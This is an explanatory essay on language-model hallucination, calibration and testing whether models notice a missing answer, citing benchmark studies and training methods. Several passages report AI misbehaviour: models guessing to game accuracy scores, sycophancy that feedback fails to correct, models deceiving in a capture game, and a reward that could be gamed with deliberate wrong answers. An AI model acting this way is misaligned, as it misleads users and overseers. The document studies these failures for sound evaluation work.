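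A language model already produces false answers in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has learned to match the text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once are the singletons that the Good–Turing estimate counts. After further training, a model could avoid these errors by answering only the questions it has reliable answers to and otherwise saying "I don't know".

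Common tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

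Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Developers use accuracy scores to choose training data and methods, so the incentive to guess affects the models they release.

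Their remedy is to subtract *L* points for a wrong answer and to state this in the question. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, when the probability *p* of being correct is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

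When wrong answers are penalized, even a small reserve can change whether a model should answer. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 80%, assuming that the right answer is on the list. If the penalty is 3, the model should answer. But if it also reserves 10% for a missing answer, the option's probability falls to 0.9 × 80%, or 72%, and the model should abstain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses 4,326 SimpleQA questions to test the effect of stated penalties. Four models answered each question either once or with a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

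| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models have replaced these four, but the scoring rules create the same incentives for any model.

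The check can detect only errors that vary between attempts. If a model never generates the right answer, it may give the same wrong answer twice and pass. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a real question.

Abstention also hides why the model abstained. A model may answer "I don't know" because two listed diagnoses are about equally probable, or because it gives substantial probability to an unlisted disease. Telling the two listed diagnoses apart takes another test, while an unlisted disease calls for new hypotheses. To distinguish these cases, the model has to report the probability it reserves for unlisted diseases as a number, and training has to score that number.

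### Scoring a small reserve

A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true probabilities. The Brier score, introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the right answer is missing from the list 5% of the time, and a model always reports a reserve of *q*. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is

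0.05 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.95 × *q*²

The logarithmic score is the surprise of what happened, measured in bits as before.

| Reserve | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0499 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | 0.42 |

Both scores are best when the model reserves 5%, but the Brier score is only slightly worse for a model that reserves nothing. A wrong reserve worsens the average Brier score by the square of the error, here 0.05², or 0.0025, so reserving nothing scores as well as reserving 10%. It takes about 300 questions before the average advantage of the right reserve is twice its standard error. If answers are missing only 1% of the time, the advantage over reserving nothing shrinks to 0.0001 and the number of questions rises to about 1,600.

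The logarithmic score enforces Cromwell's rule, because a model with no reserve receives an infinite loss if the correct answer is missing even once. A designer can't train on an infinite loss, but can set a minimum reserve of, say, 0.1%. If the model stayed at that minimum, its loss would still be 0.21 bits higher per question, on average, than with the right reserve.

### Training stated confidence

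In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that scoring answers only as right or wrong often damages calibration and leads to more false answers in other subjects. Its alternative, RLCR, asks the model to reason, answer and state its confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

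*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under RLCR, its expected reward is 0.20 if it states 100% confidence and 0.36 if it states 60%. Ordinary right-or-wrong training would give it 0.60 either way, so it would not encourage the model to report its doubt accurately. Under RLCR, a model that accurately reports its probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*², so becoming more accurate also increases its reward. The paper reports that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration.

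The logarithmic score would work badly in this formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. With natural logarithms, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a nonsense answer with zero confidence would earn 0. An honest attempt would earn more than a nonsense answer only if its chance of success were above about 65%.

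This objection applies to a reserve only when the model writes its own list, as in a system like LLM-IDEA. Such a model could propose nonsense, reserve 100% and be right that the truth is missing. A designer should therefore reward the model for including the truth and score the reserve with the Brier rule, which removes the advantage of proposing nonsense, as it does in RLCR. If somebody else supplies the list, the model can't change whether the right answer is on it, so the logarithmic score is safe.

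RLCR's single confidence figure doesn't show how much probability the model reserves for missing answers. If a model states 60% confidence in one of four options, the other 40% covers both the three remaining options and anything unlisted. A designer can separate the unlisted answers by adding "none of these" as an option and training the whole set of probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. On average, this moves the weights in the direction that improves the Brier score. But a model that gives "none of these" a probability of 1% will pick it only about once in 100 attempts, so it will learn slowly. If the trainers know the right option for every question, they can calculate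 the improvement directly. The paper recommends reinforcement learning only when trainers see just the result of the chosen option.

The same problem is worse when a model states its confidence in words. A common training method samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that, under this method, the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If every response reports a reserve of zero, a missing answer lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the comparison can't move the reserve above zero. The designer can avoid this by showing the model examples with various reserves before reinforcement learning begins.

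*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that, even after training with RLCR, the confidence models stated on code clustered at the same few values for right and wrong answers. Its method, CREDO, replaces the written confidence with a number that training can adjust directly, and learns more from answers whose outcome disagrees with the stated confidence. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and code. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps confidence in words but also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

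These gains are encouraging for ordinary uncertainty, but they don't show that the models would reserve probability for a missing answer. A model can learn how often it makes mistakes in algebra without learning when a list of diagnoses is incomplete.

### Confidence in the activations

A model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text, can contain better information about its confidence than its words. Researchers extract this information with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the activations.

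Probes on an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting were substantially better calibrated than the forecasts it wrote, and the same was true of two other models. Removing an influential news source from the prompt often changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. The probes tracked these changes much better than the reasoning did and predicted their direction in 84% of cases. A single pass before the reasoning began was enough to recover the answer and confidence the model would later give.

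A designer has good reason not to rely on written confidence alone. If the forecast is mostly settled before the reasoning starts, a paragraph about possible missing explanations may have no effect on the final number. The designer could instead check whether the model reserves probability for missing answers by training a probe on its activations, using questions with complete and incomplete lists of possible answers. The probe could reveal doubts the model doesn't express, but it can't supply a hypothesis the model has never formed, and what it learns depends on which incomplete lists the trainers provide.

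### Failures that feedback does not correct

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model that never admits uncertainty can fail to learn from people's reactions, even over time, because its view of the world is misspecified. The paper's main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and it analyzes hallucination in the same way.

Suppose people approve of 60% of agreeable replies and 80% of honest ones. A model that could estimate the two rates separately would learn to give honest replies. But in this example the model's two estimates must add up to 100%, so a higher estimate for agreeable replies means a lower one for honest replies.

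1. The model starts by always agreeing, and 60% of its replies win approval.
2. It concludes that honest replies would win approval only 40% of the time.
3. It therefore keeps agreeing and never collects the data that would correct it.

A model that starts out honest gets 80% approval, estimates that agreement would get only 20%, and stays honest. Both behaviors are stable. A model that mixes the two moves toward agreement when more than 75% of its replies are agreeable and toward honesty when fewer are. If people approve of each kind of reply less than half the time, the model switches back and forth, because low approval for one kind raises its estimate for the other. Honesty is the only stable outcome if people approve of more than half of the honest replies and fewer than half of the agreeable ones.

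A predictive check would not help the model that always agrees, because it predicts 60% approval and gets 60%. The check would reveal the misfit only if the model tried some honest replies. Likewise, a model that always answers gets no data on how people would react to "I don't know". A stated penalty avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to estimate the reward for abstaining.

Xu and colleagues tested six families of language models by giving them a record of their recent choices and rewards. The results broadly matched the theory. For example, when honest and sycophantic replies both earned approval more than half the time, some runs settled on sycophancy even though honesty was also viable.

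In a second experiment, the models chose between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it was caught. Deception paid only if the chance of being caught was below 45%. Instructions at the start told the models what to believe about that chance:

| Belief set by the instructions | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Capture is very unlikely (0% to 10%) | Deceived almost every time, even when capture was nearly certain |
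| Capture is possible (10% to 60%) | Deceived less as capture became more likely, but often did not stop |
| Capture is very likely (90% to 100%) | Almost never deceived, even when capture never happened |

This evidence is too weak to establish the theory, because the models may simply have followed their instructions and their weights did not change during the experiment. The experiment shows that a fixed belief can override contrary evidence in the prompt, but not that ordinary training produces such beliefs.

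The proposed remedy is to design models that cannot represent beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. For example, a component that estimates risk could have a minimum output. This is the opposite of a reserve, since it deliberately gives some hypotheses zero probability. It can work when the designer knows which direction is safe, as in the deception game. But a medical system that cannot represent a treatment as safe will withhold good treatments, and no amount of data will correct it. The designer also has to know in advance which beliefs are dangerous, so the method does little about hazards nobody has thought of.

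### Whether training can cover unforeseen absences

The obvious way to train a reserve is to take questions with known answers, remove some of the answers from the lists, and reward the model for noticing. This teaches the model how often the trainers removed answers, as well as how to recognize a gap. If they removed half of them, a model may learn to report a 60% reserve when a list looks somewhat suspicious. If only 5% of real lists are incomplete, the designer has to correct the odds:

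corrected odds = reported odds × (real odds of absence / training odds of absence)

Here, the reported odds are 1.5 to 1, and the correction multiplies them by 5/95, which lowers the reserve to about 7%. This correction assumes that incomplete lists look the same in training and in use, which may be false.

A more basic objection is that trainers can only create absences they have thought of. If they delete the correct diagnosis from a list of five, a model may recognize the gap because the other four fit badly. This doesn't teach it to suspect contaminated test strips, or a disease that medicine has no concept for. The trainers can add such cases once they think of them, but other kinds will still be missing. Their list of ways an answer can be missing is itself a model class, so it needs its own catch-all hypothesis. The image network trained with an "unseen" label had this problem.

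A model could still learn something useful, even though the regress rules out a guarantee. People who have been surprised by several kinds of error sometimes become more careful about new ones. A model might likewise learn general signs that a list of explanations is incomplete, such as every explanation needing an unlikely coincidence. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and good calibration on new subjects doesn't answer it. A model trained on medical questions with deleted answers may do well on similar legal questions just because the gap is of the same kind.

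Trainers could get better evidence by testing the model on a reason for missing answers that it didn't see in training. For example, they could train it on deleted options, false premises and faulty instruments, then test it on lists that are incomplete because a concept is missing. They would repeat this with each reason held out in turn and compare the gain on the held-out reason with the gain on those used in training. They would also have to test complete lists, since a model that always reserves 50% for an unlisted answer will score well whenever the answer is missing. People who haven't seen the training set should supply the held-out cases. Old records whose true explanation emerged only later would be especially useful, provided the explanation doesn't appear in the model's training text.

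If the gains carry over to most held-out kinds, the designer has some reason to expect them to carry over to a new one. The number of kinds matters more than the number of questions, because 10,000 questions of one kind are only one test of transfer. The designer can also keep a log of missing answers found while the model is in use and sort them by kind. If 6 of 200 entries are the only examples of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate gives a 3% chance that the next missing answer will be of a kind not yet in the log. This estimate covers only missing answers that somebody notices.

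## Testing whether a model leaves room for a missing answer

The simplest way to test whether a model notices a missing answer is to ask it the same multiple-choice question twice, allowing it to abstain both times. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with another wrong one. The model makes a false commitment if it picks any option in the second version, and it abstains needlessly if it declines to answer the first.

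The tester has to count both errors: committing to an answer when the correct one is missing, and abstaining when it is present. A model that always abstains never makes a false commitment, and one that abstains at random half the time makes them in only 50% of cases, but neither detects that the answer is missing. The tester can measure detection by how much more often a model abstains when the correct answer is removed, and for both of these models the difference is zero.

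### Eight models on Arctic science

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models this way on 194 questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. Each model answered both versions of every question three times, giving 9,312 responses.

| Model | Needless abstention | False commitment | Rise in abstention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 |
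| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 |
| *Always abstains* | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Astra does far better than Fable 5.1 on false commitment, mostly because it abstains more often in general. Removing the right answer raised the two models' abstention rates by almost the same amount. The average rise across the eight models was only 5.05 points. After a correction for testing eight models at once, the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

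The published rates also imply that when the right answer was among the options, Astra answered about 37% of the time, and roughly nine in ten of those answers were correct. If it had noticed every time such an answer was removed, its false-commitment rate would have been about 3%. The actual rate was 26%, so when the right answer was missing, Astra often chose a wrong option on questions it could otherwise have answered correctly.

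A small rise can occur because a model can't identify the right answer, even if it allows for gaps in the list. Terra, which hardly ever abstained, was right only about half the time when the answer was present, and a model that can't identify the right answer can't tell when it is missing. For the same reason, some of the abstentions counted as needless may have been sensible. Language models wrote and checked the questions without review by Arctic specialists, so some of the options marked wrong may be right.

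### Questions the model can solve

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, dealt with both problems. They started with 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions and dropped 47 because the official answer was doubtful and 72 because another option might also be right. One of the 72 asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The official answer was 1:04, but 15:60 was also an option, so removing the official answer would have left a correct one.

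Each model answered the remaining 1,118 questions in three runs with the right option present, and the main comparison used only the questions it got right every time. With that option removed, GPT-5 still chose one of the others 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. GPT-5-mini's rate was 42% on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, compared with 13% in mathematics.

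Restricting the test to questions the model can solve makes it fairer but leaves out the cases most like a hypothesis nobody has thought of. A model that works out the ratio as 1:4 only has to check whether 1:4 is on the list, whereas the food inspector had not thought of contaminated strips and so had no answer to look for. A model that fails this test will probably also fail to notice a missing answer it can't work out, but passing is weak evidence that it would notice one.

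### What instructions and formats change

Kim and Jung also varied the instructions. For questions each model had reliably solved, the table shows false-commitment rates when a right answer earned four points and a wrong one lost one.

| Instruction about abstaining | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the expected score | 23.5% | 75.7% | 31.2% |
| Abstain if unsure | 21.5% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
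| Abstain if none of the choices is correct | 12.8% | 45.5% | 9.1% |

Mentioning that every choice might be wrong helped all six models in this comparison, while telling them to abstain if unsure had mixed results. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to two points changed no model's rate by more than 1.5 points. This doesn't show that models ignore penalties, because a right answer earns four points, so even with the two-point penalty, answering is worthwhile above 33% confidence. A model that is 60% sure of a wrong option should still choose it. A penalty of 36 points would be a much better test because it raises the threshold to 90%.

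Where the permission to abstain appears also matters. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares three formats for asking questions about long passages. In the main format, answer pooling, a model receives five questions about one passage and a single list of all their options, and matches each question to an option. Deleting two correct answers from the list leaves two questions without a correct answer. The other two formats ask the same questions one at a time.

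| Format | False commitment across eleven models |
|---|---|
| Pooled list, "none" allowed in the instructions | 17% to 100% |
| Separate questions, "none" allowed in the instructions | 12% to 97.5% |
| Separate questions, "none" printed as an option | 10% to 56% |

Printing "none" as an option reduced false commitment in every model, but it raised needless abstention in ten of the eleven compared with the pooled list. For Qwen3-8B, needless abstention rose from 0% to 19%. Eltahir and colleagues conclude that an abstention rate has to be reported with the format that produced it.

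Accuracy did not predict these rates well. In the pooled format, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of the answerable questions right, but their false-commitment rates were 28% and 70%. All the models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better with more.

Reasoning helped in *When No Answer Is Correct*, a study of questions about videos by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026). When they asked Qwen3-VL to check each option against the video, it correctly chose "none of the above" 48% of the time, up from 17%. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67% to 64%, and its answers grew from about eight tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 1,000. With no hint that the answer might be missing, no model tested under the standard prompt noticed that it was missing more than 2.4% of the time on either video collection.

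Neither the mathematics study nor the video study let models abstain when the right answer was on the list, so neither could measure needless abstention. A prompt that made a model abstain on every question would have received a perfect score.

### Confidence and the choice of wrong options

Wang and colleagues tested whether six video models became less confident when the right answer was removed from the options. The probability each model gave to the option it chose stayed close to its earlier level. The listed "none of the above" option, the closest thing to a reserve in this format, usually got a probability close to zero. A monitor that flags low confidence would therefore have missed most of the cases where a model chose a wrong option. These models were older and mostly small, so the check is worth repeating on any model a designer plans to use.

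When Wang and colleagues gave models more frames from each video, the models answered ordinary questions better but detected missing answers less often. Repeating one frame to lengthen the input had little effect on the one model they tested this way, so the extra visual content seems to have caused the drop in detection.

The difficulty of a test also depends on the wrong options. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) removed the right description from questions about pictures of birds and dogs. When the remaining options described similar species or breeds without naming them, two models correctly chose "none of the above" between 3% and 33.5% of the time. When the options came from unrelated subjects, both models were right almost every time, so a test with easy wrong options can make an unsafe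 model look safe.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also blurred the pictures while keeping the right description on the list. One model chose "none of the above" 85% to 97% of the time, and the other only 5% to 10%. The first model's caution is reasonable if the blur hid the animal, but its answer was still false because the right description was listed. A test designer needs to offer "cannot tell" as a separate choice to distinguish a missing answer from poor evidence.

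### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Many systems state probabilities instead of choosing an option. A tester can check these without knowing the right answers by using the law of total probability. The probability of an event must equal its average probability across the possible explanations, weighted by how probable each explanation is.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models' answers obey this law. In one invented example, several newspapers report on whether a factory will close. The records imply a 25.8% chance that one of the papers is a careful source. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if that paper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

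0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

If a model gives these four figures but answers 40% when asked directly about the factory, its answers are inconsistent. Potash asked for each figure in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. All seven models received the same 1,590 prompts.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent models. Their direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap about 4.5 times as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's, measured in log odds. Rewording the questions showed that some gaps were noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them.

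Large gaps were a useful warning because, in every model, direct answers with a large gap were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a small gap. LawZero's safety case relies on a predictor whose probabilities are consistent in this way, so the check is relevant to any system built on that plan.

It cannot reveal a missing explanation, though. In Potash's questions, every source is either careful or careless and each machine has exactly one of three faults, so the lists are complete by definition. The food inspector would also have passed, because before her first test she could have stated exactly the 10.5% chance of a positive result that her two hypotheses implied, even though the strips were contaminated.

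A designer can adapt the check to test the reserve, as the fault-tree experiments did with people. Suppose the designer lists four causes and the model assigns them 30%, 25%, 20% and 10%, leaving 15% for "something else". In a separate conversation, the designer lists only the first two. "Something else" should now get 45%, which is the original 15% plus the 20% and 10% from the omitted causes. If it gets much less, the model has the same bias as the people in those experiments.

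### Training without the strongest storms

Removing an option from a test doesn't change what the model knows, so a stricter experiment removes a phenomenon from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, to test whether it could learn how they behave from weaker storms.

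1. They took weather records from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample with very low air pressure anywhere in the tropics. This cut about a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale.
2. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.
3. They made two more data sets by removing strong storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific.
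4. They trained five networks on each of these four data sets and five on the full records, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The networks trained on the full records and the control data forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Those trained without any strong tropical storms failed. They produced 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 from slightly different starting conditions, and in every one the storm weakened at first and never came close to its real strength. The agreement among these forecasts didn't make them reliable, because the networks that produced them all had the same gap in their training data.

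The networks otherwise performed about as well as those trained on all the data, including when forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. A designer who had only standard test scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The networks' training data included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics. Sun and colleagues think these examples didn't help because such storms develop differently. Networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better there than networks trained without them from any ocean, because they could apply what they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. They usually did not do as well as the fully trained networks. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* extends this work to Dubai's record rainfall in 2024, and Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in SIAM News that other AI weather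 models can also forecast extreme rain that is new to one region but common in others.

Newer systems forecast cyclones far better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with a leading physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025. The best AI model, FGN, predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the storms, but it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model, trained partly on a worldwide database of past cyclones, that gives a day or more of extra warning on average compared with leading operational models. Because these models trained on strong storms, their results don't show whether AI could forecast such storms as well without those examples. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* finds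 that AI models still do worse than physics-based ones on events beyond the historical record.

This test comes closest, of those described here, to simulating a hypothesis nobody has thought of, because the networks had no examples of what was missing. But the researchers knew what they had removed and where to look for the failure. If a model fails such a test, good ordinary scores were hiding a serious gap. If it passes, it can cope with one kind of novelty, provided that nothing similar remained in the training data. Few people run such experiments because training is expensive, and someone who buys a finished model usually can't run them.

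### A test plan for a deployed model

Suppose the inspectorate wants a language model to read reports of spoiled inspections and either choose the cause from a list of 20 or answer "none of these" or "cannot tell". The figures below are invented, except for the statistical limits.

**Cases.** The inspectorate collects 300 unpublished solved cases, and specialists check that each has only one right cause on the list. The inspectorate gives the model each case three times, in separate conversations and in the format that staff will use. The first version of the list includes the right cause. The other two omit it, leaving closely related causes in one and unrelated causes in the other. The inspectorate also finds 60 old, unpublished cases whose cause was on nobody's list at the time, and gives the model only the evidence and the list that existed then.

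**Pass mark.** Judging by the log of past inspections, 5% of real cases have an unlisted cause. In 1,000 cases, a 10% false-commitment rate would therefore produce five wrong diagnoses, and a 10% rate of needless abstention would send 95 cases to staff. The inspectorate decides it can accept both. For the 60 old cases, which are much harder, it accepts a false-commitment rate of 20%.

**Sample size.** The measured error rate has to be far enough below the limit to make a lucky pass unlikely. With 300 cases and a limit of 10%, the model passes if it makes at most 21 errors. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass less than 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 5% would pass about 95% of the time. With 60 cases and a limit of 20%, the model can make at most six errors. Repeated answers to the same question don't count as new cases because they are related. Wilcox and colleagues therefore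 treated all the responses to a question as one unit when they estimated their margins of error. Even with 194 questions, their estimate of Fable 5.1's rise in abstention ranged from 5.7 to 16.1 points.

| Test | Cases | Errors | Rate | Most errors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cause present: needless abstention | 300 | 17 | 5.7% | 21 | Pass |
| Right cause missing, unrelated options: false commitment | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 21 | Pass |
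| Right cause missing, related options: false commitment | 300 | 41 | 13.7% | 21 | Fail |
| Cause unknown at the time: false commitment | 60 | 17 | 28.3% | 6 | Fail |

If the inspectorate had combined the two tests that left out the correct cause, the rate would have been about 7% and the model would have passed. The separate rows show that the model detects a missing cause mainly when the alternatives are obviously wrong. The inspectorate could change the instructions to say that every listed cause may be wrong, but it would then need new cases for the second test, because these results would have prompted the change. Until the model passes, staff can use it to suggest causes but should not act on its choice alone.

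**Monitoring.** After release, a specialist diagnoses 50 randomly chosen cases each month without seeing the list or the model's answer. Only two or three of them will have an unlisted cause, so this audit finds real gaps but takes a long time to measure the false-commitment rate. To measure it faster, the inspectorate also takes 20 newly solved cases each month, removes each case's correct cause from the list, and runs the cases through the live system.

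It can monitor these results continuously with a bet like the food inspector's, this time against the claim that the false-commitment rate is at most 10%. It starts with one dollar and multiplies its money by 3 after each false commitment and by 0.78 after each correct abstention. These multipliers come from comparing a rival rate of 30% with the claimed limit of 10%. As before, raising an alarm at $20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. Six false commitments in the first 20 cases would bring the total to about $22.

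When the audit finds an unlisted cause, the inspectorate adds it to the list and keeps the case for future tests that use the old list. It repeats the full test whenever the supplier updates the model or anyone changes the instructions.
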